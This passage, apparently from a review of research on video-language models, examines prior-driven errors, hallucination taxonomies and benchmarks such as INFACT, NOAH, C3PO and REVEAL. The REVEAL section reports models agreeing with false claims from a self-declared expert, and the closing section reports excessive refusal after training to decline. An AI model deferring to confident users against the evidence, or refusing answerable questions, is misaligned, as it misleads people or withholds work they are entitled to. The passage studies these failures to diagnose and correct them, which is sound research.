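Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 18% across the six locales without any frames and 44.4% with the video, a gain of about 26 points. A few of those points probably come from sound, since adding the audio track to the frames raised the model's score by 4.3 points on average.

The supplement to *CURVE* concludes from the 18% score that world knowledge and clues in the wording can't answer the questions. That is reasonable for most of the questions, but 18% is a fair amount to get right without the video when there are no options to pick from. The result also doesn't show that the model stops relying on cultural expectations once it has the video.

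One reason is that a text-only test counts only correct expectations. If a model expects the bonfire first and the video shows the sweets first, its text-only answer is wrong and lowers the score. If it gives the same answer with the video, it is wrong again. So a strongly biased model can have a low text-only score, particularly on a benchmark that excludes questions where expectation was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't ignore the video altogether, or it would have scored about 18% with it. But it still got more than half the questions wrong, and an unknown share of those answers may have come from expectation.

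Frames can also create expectations about what happens in a video. A question that asks what the woman does after she puts down the tray suggests very little without the video, but one frame of marigolds and a sacred fire is enough to suggest a Hindu wedding and the sequence of events expected at one. The model could then answer from its knowledge of weddings without following what this woman does. A text-only test can't detect this because the model never receives the frame that suggests a wedding.

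A model's score also depends on its prior knowledge. In *VIDEONORMS*, Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether characters in American and Chinese television shows were following or breaking a given social norm. They measured accuracy with macro F1, which is scored out of 100 and gives both answers equal weight. For the American shows, the open model InternVL3.5 did nearly as well from the transcript alone (69.4) as from the transcript and video together (71.5). For the Chinese shows, it scored 42.5 from the transcript alone and 61.5 from the video alone.

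Judged by the transcript, the Chinese questions seem to depend far more on the video. The model may have less prior knowledge of how Chinese conversations go. The researchers suggest two other explanations, poorer automatic transcripts in Chinese and a greater reliance on gesture and gaze. If prior knowledge is part of the reason, a model with more of it would be able to answer more of the questions from text alone.

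Models' cultural knowledge is improving quickly. On *MSQA* (2026), a text-only test of facts about many cultures, GPT-5.2 answered 44.5% of questions correctly, GPT-5.5 55.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.9%. The 18% on MINERVA-Cultural was scored by a 2025 model, and a newer one might score higher on the same questions without frames. Newer models also rarely decline to answer when they don't know. GPT-5.5 answered 43.2% of the MSQA questions incorrectly and declined only 1.7%.

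Some evidence suggests that the models don't rely on cultural knowledge alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MINERVA-Cultural kept rising as the number of frames increased from 1 to 512, though the gains shrank. One frame is often enough to identify a festival or a sport, so a model that relied only on the setting should have stopped improving early. Within five rounds of hints, the models also solved 99.7% of the questions they had failed, so they generally used evidence once it was put into words. Tong and colleagues found much the same with their impossible videos. Much of the problem is apparently extracting the evidence from the frames.

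A researcher could learn more by comparing the model's wrong answers with and without the video. In an open-ended test, a model is unlikely to give the same wrong name or number twice by chance, so an identical mistake in both runs would suggest that the video did not influence it. This comparison would still miss expectations triggered by the video's frames. To detect those, the researcher would need two videos of the same kind of ceremony with different outcomes.

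### Defaults to the better-known culture

In *VideoVista-CulturalLingo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models a multiple-choice question about a video of cooking from Jiangxi, a province in southern China. Most wrongly chose stir-fried yellow beef, a signature dish of neighbouring Hunan. Both cuisines use a lot of chilli, but Hunan's is much better known inside and outside China. The researchers conclude that models "default to dominant cultural representations" and overlook local differences. Every model correctly answered a similar question about European food.

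In this example, the dominant culture is that of another Chinese province, not the West, so a model can know a good deal about Chinese food and still make this mistake. The example also fits the idea that frames can trigger an expectation, since the video does show chillies and the models seem to have inferred Hunan from them without identifying the dish.

Chen and colleagues see a systematic bias in favour of Western cultures, but two of the models they tested did almost as well on Chinese culture as on American, and much better on European culture than on either. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 62.3% on questions about Chinese culture, 64.8% on American and 77.6% on European. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a Chinese model, got 65.8%, 67.8% and 80.6%. Other models did much worse on Chinese culture than on either of the others. GPT-4o got 57.1% against 71.9% and 76.6%, and the open model VideoLLaMA3 got 45.5% against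 55.8% and 59.2%. With roughly 200 questions per culture, differences of two or three points mean little, and the European questions may have been easier.

Varimalla and colleagues found a wider gap between cultures when they asked a model to describe norms rather than choose an answer. Gemini 2.0 Pro drafted notes on the social norms in each television clip, and annotators from the relevant culture corrected them. The annotators changed 18–26% of the entries for the American shows and 42–53% for the Chinese ones. The Chinese annotators also disagreed with each other much more, so not every change corrected a clear mistake. The rates also don't show whether the model put American norms in place of Chinese ones or just described the scenes badly.

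The dish example is similarly ambiguous, because two plates of beef with chilli can look alike. Showing the models Hunan dishes as well, with Jiangxi dishes among the options, would help to show which explanation is right. If the models mistook each cuisine for the other equally often, the likely cause would be that the dishes look similar. If they often called Jiangxi dishes Hunanese but seldom made the opposite mistake, they would be favouring the more famous cuisine, much as the models in SOMA favoured the right hand.

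## How the error differs from hallucination and from misperception

When a model mistakes a Jiangxi dish for a Hunan one, it may have misperceived the food or defaulted to the better-known cuisine, and both causes produce the same answer. Invented examples are easier to classify because their writer can decide what caused each answer.

### One cook, five replies

Imagine a clip of a cook at a stove, made up purely as an illustration. A spoon goes round in a pot, but both of the cook's hands are out of frame. The question is which hand is stirring. A model might reply:

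- "Right, as most people do."
- "Right, I can see it."
- "The video does not show it."

The last reply is an abstention and the best of the three. The other two both name the right hand, probably for the same reason, but only "Right, I can see it" is a hallucination, because it reports seeing something the clip doesn't show. "Right, as most people do" is openly a guess, so it doesn't mislead anyone about the footage.

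In a second clip, the cook faces the camera and stirs with the left hand in plain view. Two models answer "Right" for different reasons, which can't be identified from the answer alone. One makes a perceptual error. Because the cook faces the camera, the left hand appears on the right side of the picture, and the model mistakes the side of the picture for the side of the body. The other model's error is prior-driven, since it would have answered "Right" whatever the cook was doing.

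"Hallucination" describes what an answer says about the video and "prior-driven" describes why the model gave it, so one answer can be both, as "Right, I can see it" probably is. Tashkovska and colleagues can therefore include invented observations in their definition of prior-driven inference.

Hallucination and prior-knowledge bias can each occur without the other. If a model mistook an oven glove hanging beside a pot for a right hand, it would report a hand that isn't there because it misread the video, not because it expected a hand. If a model answers "right" only because it expects cooks to be right-handed, it will be correct whenever the cook is right-handed, so a count of false statements will miss the bias.

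A knowledge gap is another possible cause. Suppose the question is what the cook is stirring with, and the answer is a spurtle, a wooden rod that Scots use for porridge. If a model describes the rod accurately but can't name it, it lacks a fact. If it has never learned the word and says "a wooden spoon" because that is what people usually stir with, the gap and the expectation produce the error together.

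### Broader uses of "hallucination"

Many researchers use "hallucination" for nearly all of these errors. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines video hallucinations as plausible outputs that "contradict the observable spatiotemporal evidence in the input video". Both "Right" replies about the left-handed cook fit this definition, whatever caused them. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026), which tests programs that look for such errors, classifies miscounts of visible objects and mistakes about actions as hallucinations.

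*Dr.V* (Luo, Wu et al., 2025) uses the category "perceptive hallucination" for mistakes about colour, number, position and on-screen text. The paper criticises most benchmarks for recording that a hallucination occurred but not where or why. To help show where, it marks the relevant objects and moments in 4,974 videos. But its 14 types mostly classify errors by the kind of content the model got wrong. If a model calls a green banana yellow, that counts as a colour error whether the model misread the frame or just expected bananas to be yellow.

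The survey by Huang and colleagues comes closer to sorting errors by cause. In a "dynamic distortion", the evidence is visible but the model gets the order, duration, number or identity wrong. In a "content fabrication", the claim comes from prior knowledge or sound, without clear visual evidence. They illustrate the difference with the answer "The person is standing up", which is a distortion if the video shows the person sitting down and the model reverses the movement, but a fabrication if the video shows neither movement.

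Inferring the cause from what is visible, as this rule requires, doesn't always work. In one of the survey's examples of fabrication, a model says a watermelon broke when someone shot it, although the video shows it intact. The evidence is visible, but it contradicts the claim. The left-handed cook could count as either a fabrication or a distortion. "Right" looks like a fabrication because no right hand is stirring, but it also looks like a distortion because a hand is visibly stirring and the model got a detail of it wrong.

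Sometimes an invented detail happens to be true. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a test question about why the man in a video is angry, where the correct answer is that the woman called him "moonpie". A model without the video might reach this answer by inventing a conversation that fits the options. Zhang and colleagues call this a fortunate hallucination, but comparing the answer with the video would reveal no error, because the only fault is in how the model arrived at it.

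In *MM-THEBench*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for hallucinated steps in the reasoning of 14 models, and sorted the steps into errors of knowledge, perception and reasoning. On questions about images, fewer than 15% of correct answers had such steps, compared with more than 30% of wrong ones. So a correct answer makes sound reasoning more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

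### Four checks for an annotator

An annotator can work out much of this with four checks. The first two use existing material, and the other two require running the model again.

| Check | What it requires | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence visible? | The answer and the frames the model received | Whether the model should have answered or abstained |
| Does the answer assert an observation? | The answer alone | Whether the answer could be a hallucination |
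| Does the answer survive removal of the video? | A new run without the video, or with blank frames | Whether the question and prior knowledge are enough to produce it |
| Does the answer change when the video is altered? | A new run with an edited video | Whether the answer depends on the detail that changed |

The first two checks are enough to identify "Right, I can see it" as a hallucination. For the second check, annotators need a rule about cautious wording. In *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026), a study of picture descriptions, annotators counted phrases such as "it seems like" or "there might be" as hallucinations only when they came with a concrete factual error. This rule is fair, but it lets a model lower its hallucination count by hedging, without using the picture any better.

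Removing the video doesn't show which of the two "Right" replies about the left-handed cook came from prior knowledge and which from misreading the frame. The model that relied on prior knowledge will answer "right" again, but the model that misread the frame may well do the same, because "right" is the best guess without the video.

Mirroring the clip distinguishes a model that confuses left and right from one that answers from habit. The cook now seems to stir with the right hand, which appears on the left side of the picture. The first model switches to "left" and is wrong again. The second still says "right" and is now correct, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy on the mirrored clip would prefer the model that ignores the video.

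A useful change to the clip with hidden hands would be a wider shot that shows the cook stirring with the left hand. If the model then answers "left", it relied on expectation in the original clip only because the hands weren't visible, which is reasonable. If it still answers "right", it is following expectation instead of the visible evidence.

Annotators who can't run the model again have to guess the cause of an error. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, sorted the errors of two small models on still pictures into types, including "Prior Bias", where the answer is plausible but "independent of actual image content". GPT-4o assigned the labels, but it received only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, so it could judge whether an answer sounded typical but not whether the model had ignored the picture. A simpler program that compared words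 had a similar problem, because an answer that shared no words with the correct one met a condition for both "Prior Bias" and "Object Blindness", which means missing an obvious object.

Erol has a good rule for choosing between causes, which is to blame the failure that, if corrected alone, would make the answer right. But to apply the rule with any certainty, a researcher has to correct that failure and run the model again. The same test works for knowledge gaps. If a researcher tells the model what a spurtle looks like and the model then names the object correctly, the missing fact was the problem.

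### Confident mistakes and missing facts

The stirring example is simple because its causes are known. Benchmarks classify real errors in different ways. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) separates errors of faithfulness, which contradict the video, from errors of factuality, which contradict world knowledge. The benchmark has 9,800 questions about real and generated videos.

A typical faithfulness question asks what colour a boy's T-shirt is. The factuality questions come in three kinds:

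- Some ask for a fact related to the video, such as when people usually celebrate the festival it shows.
- Others ask whether the steps of a procedure, such as replacing a laptop screen, are in a logical order. To make incorrect versions, the researchers shuffled segments of instructional videos.
- The rest ask whether a scene obeys the laws of physics. For these, the researchers used video generators such as Sora to create impossible scenes.

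The researchers tested 14 models with 16 frames per video. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 78.4% on faithfulness and 75.2% on factuality. GPT-5.1 came second with 68.7% and 67.8%. Without the video, every model scored between 26% and 31% on both, partly because the researchers had filtered out questions that models could answer from the text.

Faithfulness and factuality errors differ in what the answer is checked against, and prior-driven answers can be either. A model that answers "right" about the left-handed cook makes a faithfulness error. A model that approves a shuffled video of a laptop screen replacement, relying on a prior that repair videos always show the steps in order, makes a factuality error even if it has learned the correct order. A model that has never learned the order and approves the same video also makes a factuality error, but the cause is missing knowledge.

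Yang and colleagues tried to separate invented answers from missing knowledge by asking models how confident they were. They asked eight open models 369 factuality questions and analysed 888 wrong answers. They called an error "hallucination-like" if the model reported at least 70% confidence, and "knowledge-gap-like" if it reported 40% or less or said it was unsure.

| Type of wrong answer | Number | Share |
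|---|---|---|
| High confidence ("hallucination-like") | 797 | 89.75% |
| Low confidence or stated uncertainty ("knowledge-gap-like") | 39 | 4.39% |
| Other | 52 | 5.86% |

This clearly shows that the models are overconfident. It is much weaker evidence of how often they lacked a fact, because a model can be confidently wrong about something it never learned, like the one that calls a spurtle a wooden spoon. The researchers acknowledge this and call the analysis a diagnosis of behaviour, not of causes. The count of 39 includes only answers in which a model showed doubt, so the number of real knowledge gaps could be far higher.

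High confidence isn't a reliable sign of hallucination either. If a model is 90% confident that an unseen cook stirs with the right hand, its estimate is sensible. About one time in ten the cook will be left-handed, and its wrong answer will count as "hallucination-like", although the model invented nothing.

The 888 answers may also be an incomplete sample. The eight models gave 2,952 answers to the 369 questions, and open models got around half the factuality questions wrong in the main test. Either the 369 questions were easier than average, or many wrong answers were unsuitable for the analysis.

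INFACT has better evidence about causes in its altered videos. For questions that depend on the order of events, the researchers shuffled or reversed the frames, so that the original answer should no longer hold. They then calculated

temporal sensitivity = (answers that were correct and then changed) / (answers that were correct)

A low score means a model keeps its answer after the evidence for it is gone. On the factuality questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.9% and GPT-5.1 scored 40.2%, but eight of the twelve open models scored zero.

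The zero scores on the order-sensitive factuality questions have a simpler possible explanation than prior knowledge, though they look like strong evidence of it. These questions ask whether the steps of a procedure are in the correct order, so there are only two possible answers. A model that always gives the same answer will score zero without using any knowledge of repairs. Some of the videos were also presumably out of order to begin with, so "incorrect" is still the right answer after shuffling. On the faithfulness questions, which have more varied answers, no model scored zero, although the lowest score was only 1.2%.

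In the same experiment, the researchers also shuffled videos for seven open models on questions where order doesn't matter. The models still changed 4.5% to 9% of their correct answers, compared with 14% to 28% where order did matter. Because an answer can change even when the edit is irrelevant to the question, an annotator who alters a single video and gets a different answer should repeat the test before drawing a conclusion.

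Researchers also need to check that the edit hasn't changed the correct answer. Yang and colleagues asked three people to answer 200 questions for each type of blur, noise or other damage that was supposed to leave that answer intact. The majority answer matched the original at least 99.5% of the time, but with misleading subtitles the figure fell to 94.5%.

Subtitles can cause another kind of error. When the researchers overlaid false or irrelevant subtitles, VideoLLaMA2 kept only 56.4% of its correct faithfulness answers, while Gemini 3 Flash kept 91.4%. A model that bases its answer on a false subtitle may have read it correctly, so the error need not be misperception. The error also doesn't come from prior knowledge of what usually happens, since the false claim was in the video.

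### Events invented or left out for the sake of a story

Expectations can also come from the story a video seems to tell. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *NOAH*, use the term "narrative prior" for a model's tendency to prefer a coherent storyline over what the video shows. They argue that this tendency leads models to invent events that connect two scenes and to leave out events that don't fit the storyline. In one of their examples, a model describes a vacuum cleaner advert but omits the part with a noise meter.

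Prior knowledge can also lead a model to leave an event out of its answer. Such an omission is neither a hallucination nor a misreading in the usual sense, because the model makes no claim about the missing event. Researchers who look for prior-knowledge bias only among false statements will miss these omissions.

To test the idea, Lee and colleagues took 1,000 videos and inserted a clip from a different video into each. They varied the clip's similarity to the original video (high, medium or low) and its position (start, middle or end), which gave nine versions of each video, or 9,000 in all. Models then described the videos and answered yes-or-no questions about them, with more than 60,000 test items in total. GPT-4o compared each description with a list of the events in the video.

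| Model | Descriptions with at least one invented event | Descriptions with at least one original event missing | Inserted events missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2% | 56.8% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 86.4% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.5% | 93.5% | 34.4% |
| Video-LLaVA | 76.6% | 99.9% | 85.9% |

These high rates include perceptual errors, because Lee and colleagues count an event as a hallucination if the model either invented it or misinterpreted a real one. The judge also worked from a written list of events, so it could mark a real event as invented if the list left it out. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge instead, the share of LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions with an invented event fell from 70.9% to 59.3%, although the two judges ranked the models similarly.

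A smaller experiment shows the inserted clip's effect more clearly. Three models described the original videos from eight frames, then again with one frame from the inserted clip added to the same eight. The share of invented events rose for all three, from 48.3% to 52.3% for Video-LLaVA, from 46.3% to 47.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 24.9% to 26.6% for LLaVA-OneVision. Most of the invented events, however, were there before the researchers inserted anything. Some of those may still come from a narrative prior, since an ordinary video can also lead a model to complete a story, but the experiment can't show how many.

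The evidence on omissions has a different weakness. Video-LLaVA missed 80.8% of the events in the inserted clips when it received the clips alone, and 90.7% when they were part of a longer video. Lee and colleagues conclude that models ignore the clip to keep the story coherent. But the model received eight frames of the clip when it was shown alone and only one when it was part of the longer video. The model may have left out the event because it had much less evidence of it.

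For LLaVA-OneVision, errors were more common when the inserted clip was similar to the rest of the video. If the model dropped events because they didn't fit the story, similar clips should have caused fewer errors. Perhaps the model didn't detect that the clip was a separate event.

Some of the yes-or-no questions are about plausible events that never happened. Lee and colleagues wrote 306 of these by hand and paired each with a question about a real event from the same video. A model gets credit only if it accepts the real event and rejects the false one, so random guessing would score 25%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 79.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 66.8% and GPT-4o 47.1%. LongVA scored 2.9%, so far below chance that it must have given the same answer to both questions nearly every time, or got them the wrong way round. A general preference for "yes" would produce such a low score regardless of the story.

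More frames helped some models but not others. mPLUG-Owl3 missed 57.2% of inserted events with 8 frames and 33.6% with 64, which suggests that 8 frames gave it too little evidence. LLaVA-NeXT-Video missed about 75% with either number. That is more consistent with a model that disregards the clip, although it could also mean that the model can't make good use of extra frames.

### What a merged category hides

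Some researchers put invention and expectation in a single category. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 3,404 tasks that combine video, sound, still images and text. Some tasks require a model to combine information from several sources, while in others the sources contradict each other and the model has to work out which to believe. Models answer in a few words, with no options to choose from. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 73.17%, while people scored 88.64% on a sample of 250 tasks.

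The researchers illustrate a failure they call "Hallucination/Prior Bias" with a video of a man who loses his grip and balance while lifting a large television and drops it. A voice wrongly says that he tripped over a toolbox. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that he had let go with one hand to swat at an insect.

There is no insect in the video, so this is a hallucination. It is much less clear whether the error is also prior-driven. People do swat at insects, but that is not the usual reason for dropping a television. The model may have misread a real movement of the man's hand and then invented an insect to explain it. In that case, the error began with perception, and expectation supplied only the explanation. A researcher could test this by cutting or covering the hand movement and checking whether the insect disappears from the answer.

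C3PO's two other kinds of failure are easier to tell apart from this one. In "dominance", a model relies on one source and ignores the rest. For example, a rider on a sand slope flips forward because the nose of the board digs in, but a voice says the board snapped, and the model repeats this. In "incomplete fusion", a model uses several sources but combines them badly. Across ten open models, dominance accounted for 86–95% of failures and incomplete fusion for 5–14%.

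Those two shares add up to about 100%, which leaves no room for "Hallucination/Prior Bias" as a separate category. A more detailed breakdown puts prior knowledge under "dominance by text or prior", which makes up 67% of failures on tasks where a voice gives a false cause for a visible event. The text in most tasks is only a short question, so it would be hard to separate reliance on text from reliance on prior knowledge. But Mukherjee and colleagues explain the 67% partly by models accepting the spoken story without checking the video. Training a model to doubt its own expectations might do nothing to correct this misplaced trust in what it was told.

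There is a reasonable case for merging the categories anyway. A false answer does the same harm to someone who relies on it, whether it came from prior knowledge or a misread frame. A system that only has to catch false statements doesn't have to identify the cause either. Luo and colleagues built one that uses other programs to find the relevant objects and moments in the video, compares them with the answer and sends the model corrections.

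Annotators can also check whether a video supports a claim much more easily than they can find out why a model made it, so a single category they apply consistently may be more useful than two they mix up.

The strongest argument is that the causes often act together. When the evidence is weak and the expectation is strong, as in SOMA's questions about hands, either a sharper frame or a weaker expectation would correct the answer, so it makes little sense to attribute the error to only one cause.

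Even so, the distinction matters to anyone who wants to fix the model. Huang and colleagues' survey recommends different remedies for its two main types: encoders that preserve more information about movement for distortions, and training on examples that contradict expectation for fabrications. A developer who knows only that a model "hallucinates" can't choose between them. A better encoder won't help a model that ignores clear footage. If the model can't make out the cook's hand, training it on videos of left-handed cooks won't fix that.

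Annotators can avoid much of the problem by recording an answer's content separately from its cause. If the answer is "Right, I can see it" and the hands are out of frame, an annotator can label it a hallucination immediately and leave the cause blank until someone has rerun the model.

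## REVEAL: questions about blank videos and missing evidence

The simplest way to test what a model does without evidence is to replace the video with black frames and ask the same question. A model that relies on the footage should reply that the video shows nothing. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment with questions about cooking. It is one of five tests in REVEAL, a benchmark that a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published in February 2026. A later version adds measurements from inside Qwen models to find where visual information disappears.

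| Test | Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Reject a false claim that a self-declared expert makes about the video | 89.6% | 78.9% |
| Language shortcuts | Follow the order of cooking steps in the video, not the usual order | 94.9% | 69.1% |
| Temporal expectation | Notice reversed, shuffled, missing or mixed-in footage | 97.0% | 30.6% |
| Cross-frame integration | Answer from frames that each show only part of the picture | 92% | 8% |
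| Camera motion | Tell zooms, pans and tilts apart | 98% | 24.3% |

The "expert" in the sycophancy test is always wrong, so a model that agrees with everything scores zero. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 38.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It may defer to confident users, or it may tend to agree with whatever claim it is given. REVEAL acknowledges that distinguishing these explanations would require a matching set of true claims.

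In the temporal test, Gemini noticed 91.3% of changes to the picture, such as a colour tint or an inserted bus, but missed most changes to timing. When shown a reversed video of a burning candle, a model described the wax melting as usual.

### Cooking steps in the wrong order

The language-shortcut test uses YouCook2, a collection of cooking videos in which people have marked where each step begins and ends. Recipes suit this test because their steps usually come in a predictable order. The researchers cut up the videos and rearranged the steps, or replaced every frame with black. In a version for a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, Sethuraman and colleagues added a third condition that paired the cooking questions with unrelated first-person footage.

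Suppose the original video shows someone cutting vegetables, boiling water, adding seasoning and serving. The rearranged version starts with the serving and ends with the boiling water. If the question asks for the last action, the correct option is boiling the water. The three wrong options include "serve", the textbook answer, which would be right for the original video. When the video is blank or unrelated, the correct option of the four is that the question can't be answered from the video.

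The last column of the table gives the share of each model's errors, across all three conditions, in which it chose the textbook answer. If a model chose randomly among the three wrong options, this share would be about 33%.

| | Rearranged | Unrelated | Blank | Errors that match the textbook answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 96.1% | 100.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 72.4% | 8.5% | 68.1% |
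| GPT-5-nano | 24.5% | 27.8% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.4% | 23.0% | 15.6% | 64.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 17.2% | 20.5% | 18.1% | 62.9% |

Every model chose the textbook answer far more often than random errors would explain. In all three conditions, the four open models also scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so something biased them against the correct option.

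Gemini and GPT-5-nano have opposite weaknesses. Gemini almost never admitted that a blank video was blank, yet it followed most of the rearranged videos and usually recognised unrelated footage. GPT-5-nano declined more than half the questions about blank videos but did no better than guessing on the rearranged ones. A model's behaviour with a blank video is therefore a poor guide to how well it uses a real one. (The February version gave GPT-5-nano only 22.0% on blank videos. The later figure agrees with a separate breakdown by video length.)

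The blank videos lasted 33 seconds for the two commercial models and 10 seconds for the open ones, so the blank-video scores can't be compared between those groups. On questions about the first and last action, Gemini's score fell from 9.3% with 10 seconds of black video to 1.0% with 45 seconds, while GPT-5-nano's barely changed. Gemini receives more frames when a video is longer, but GPT-5-nano receives a fixed number. Sethuraman and colleagues speculate that a long run of empty visual tokens makes Gemini rely more on the text.

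The same breakdown shows how strong the expectation is. With 10 seconds of black, Gemini gave the textbook answer in 70.9% of its errors, or about 64% of all questions, and with 45 seconds that second figure rose to about 72%. These answers would all be correct in an ordinary text-only test, where the videos follow the usual order.

Results from the rearranged videos are harder to interpret than those from the blank ones, because a model that can't follow the order of events will give the usual order even if it tries to use the footage. Similarly, the models in SOMA chose the right hand when they couldn't make out the left.

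### A leading question and a black screen

Whether a model reports that a video is blank also depends on the question. Sethuraman and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B a real video, a black video or no video, each with both a neutral and a suggestive prompt. In the neutral prompt, they asked what was happening in the video. In the suggestive prompt, they asked for the last action and offered the steps of an egg recipe as options, from beating the eggs to serving.

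With the neutral prompt, the model described the real video and correctly reported that the black one showed nothing, so it could detect a black screen. The suggestive prompt made it give the same answer for both videos, repeating a claim from the prompt.

The researchers also measured how much the video changed the probabilities of the first token in the answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

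KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

where P(t) is the probability of token t with the real video and Q(t) its probability with the substitute. The sum runs over all tokens, and the result is zero if the substitute makes no difference. They tried black frames and random noise as substitutes, and added two prompts of intermediate strength.

| Prompt | Attention to the video | Real versus black | Real versus noise |
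|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 24.6% | 4.27 | 1.98 |
| Weak suggestion | 21.6% | 2.06 | not measured |
| Strong suggestion | 20.1% | 2.24 | not measured |
| Assertive suggestion | 11.8% | 0.48 | 0.10 |

With the most assertive prompt, replacing the real video with random noise barely changed the model's first token. The researchers' description of a steady decline as the suggestion gets stronger is accurate for attention, but not for the divergence for black frames, which rises slightly between the weak and the strong suggestion.

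Some of the drop probably comes from the form of the question. A description can begin with many different words, but a multiple-choice answer usually starts with one of a few letters or phrases, so the video has fewer ways to change the first token. If the real video showed someone making eggs in the usual way, the identical answers would both match it. A fairer comparison would keep the question and options the same and change only whether their wording hints at an answer.

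The attention column needs more caution. In each layer, a language model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The figures give the share of that weight on video tokens when the model starts its answer. In the layer where this share was highest, it fell from 70.6% with the neutral prompt to 35.2% with the suggestive one.

Attention weights show which tokens feed into a calculation, but not how much the result depends on them. A longer prompt also adds text tokens, which take up part of the same total attention. If an early layer copies a detail from the video tokens into the question tokens, later layers can use that detail without attending to the video. To show that low attention causes the error, researchers would have to block or restore attention to the video and check whether the answer changes. Sethuraman and colleagues leave this to future work.

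REVEAL also calls the comparison of output probabilities correlational, which seems to understate the evidence. Replacing a video with noise is an experiment, and it shows directly that the video had little effect on how this model began its answer to this prompt. It doesn't show why, or whether other models behave the same way.

### Signals that a model never encodes and signals that fade

A model can fail to use a video in two ways that look the same in its answer. The visual encoder may miss the relevant detail, or the language model may lose or override a detail that the encoder captured. The first is a perceptual error, and the second can produce a prior-driven answer. To separate them, Sethuraman and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. If a probe can correctly classify videos as running forwards or backwards, that information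 is present at the stage of the model the numbers came from.

They probed six stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers. One set of probes classified 2,600 videos as forward or reversed. The other classified 1,600 artificial videos by whether the camera zoomed in, zoomed out, panned left or panned right.

| Stage | Forward or reversed (chance: 50%) | Camera movement (chance: 25%) |
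|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1% | 39.3% |
| Connector | 71.3% | 37.8% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% | 36.1% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% | 37.4% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% | 32.8% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% | 34.2% |

The encoder barely captures camera movement, so better use of its output would not help much. It captures the direction of time fairly well, and the probe can still find it at layer 9, but by layer 18 the probe's accuracy is close to chance. Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the direction it received with learned expectations about events. This would explain the candle that melts in reverse.

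The probes show that the signal for the direction of time fades at one position in the language model, but they don't show that an expectation has replaced it. Inside the language model, the researchers probed only the last visual token. That token comes before the question, and in this kind of model each token can draw only on earlier ones, so its contents can't depend on what the user asks. The model writes its answer from later positions, which may have picked up the direction of time from the visual tokens in an earlier layer. The probes are also linear, so they can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

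Attention also changes late in the network when a user makes a false claim. The researchers compared neutral questions with false claims in three Qwen models. In the two with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, false claims barely changed attention in the first few layers but lowered the share of attention on the video by about 15 percentage points in the last layer. The average drop across all layers was about 5 points, compared with 2 in the model without instruction tuning.

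The models' answers fit this pattern. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of false claims before instruction tuning and 29.1% after it. But there was no control made of true claims, so tuning may have made the model more likely to agree with any claim, rather than weakening its use of video.

Sethuraman and colleagues also classify language shortcuts as overridden signals, although they have no probe for the order of cooking steps. The classification makes little sense for a blank video, because there is no event for the encoder to capture. The model should preserve the fact that the frames are black, and its reply to the neutral prompt shows that it can.

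Developers could use this distinction to decide where to intervene. If the encoder never captures camera movement, they have to change the encoder or its training. If the language model discards a signal it received, they can try to correct the language model, for example by training it not to agree with users just because they sound confident.

### Teaching a model to decline

Yoon and colleagues added an instruction to decline when the video doesn't contain the answer, which would be simpler than retraining. It made almost no difference on questions with a false premise, such as one about the breed of a cat that isn't in the video. LLaVA-Video with 72 billion parameters declined only 7% of the unanswerable questions it had previously answered, and the 7-billion-parameter version declined 3%.

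REVEAL reports a similar result for descriptions. The researchers cut one step from each of 100 videos and told the models to describe only what was visible, without guessing at missing steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instruction in 38% of cases, compared with 78% for people, so people evidently fill gaps too. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rejected any detail beyond the reference description, so some of the failures may be unrelated to the missing step.

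Asking about the premise separately works better. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo break each question into simpler ones, such as whether there is a cat in the video, and treated a "no" as a reason to decline the original question. This improved on the untrained model, but much less than training did, and it made the evaluation about six times as expensive.

Training required a large number of questions that can't be answered from the video. The researchers took existing descriptions of videos and changed one element in each, either an object, a relation between objects or an attribute such as a colour. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a question that fitted the altered description, with an explanation of why it couldn't be answered from the real video. This gave 30,000 training examples, which the researchers mixed with 30,000 ordinary questions so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

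They compared two training methods on three models from 2023 and 2024. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the sample answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. The last column is the excessive refusal score.

| Model | Training | Unanswerable questions it newly declines | Correct answers lost to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
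| Video-LLaVA | Fine-tuning | 66% | 50% |
| Video-LLaVA | DPO | 59% | 14% |
| VideoChat2 | Fine-tuning | 85% | 25% |
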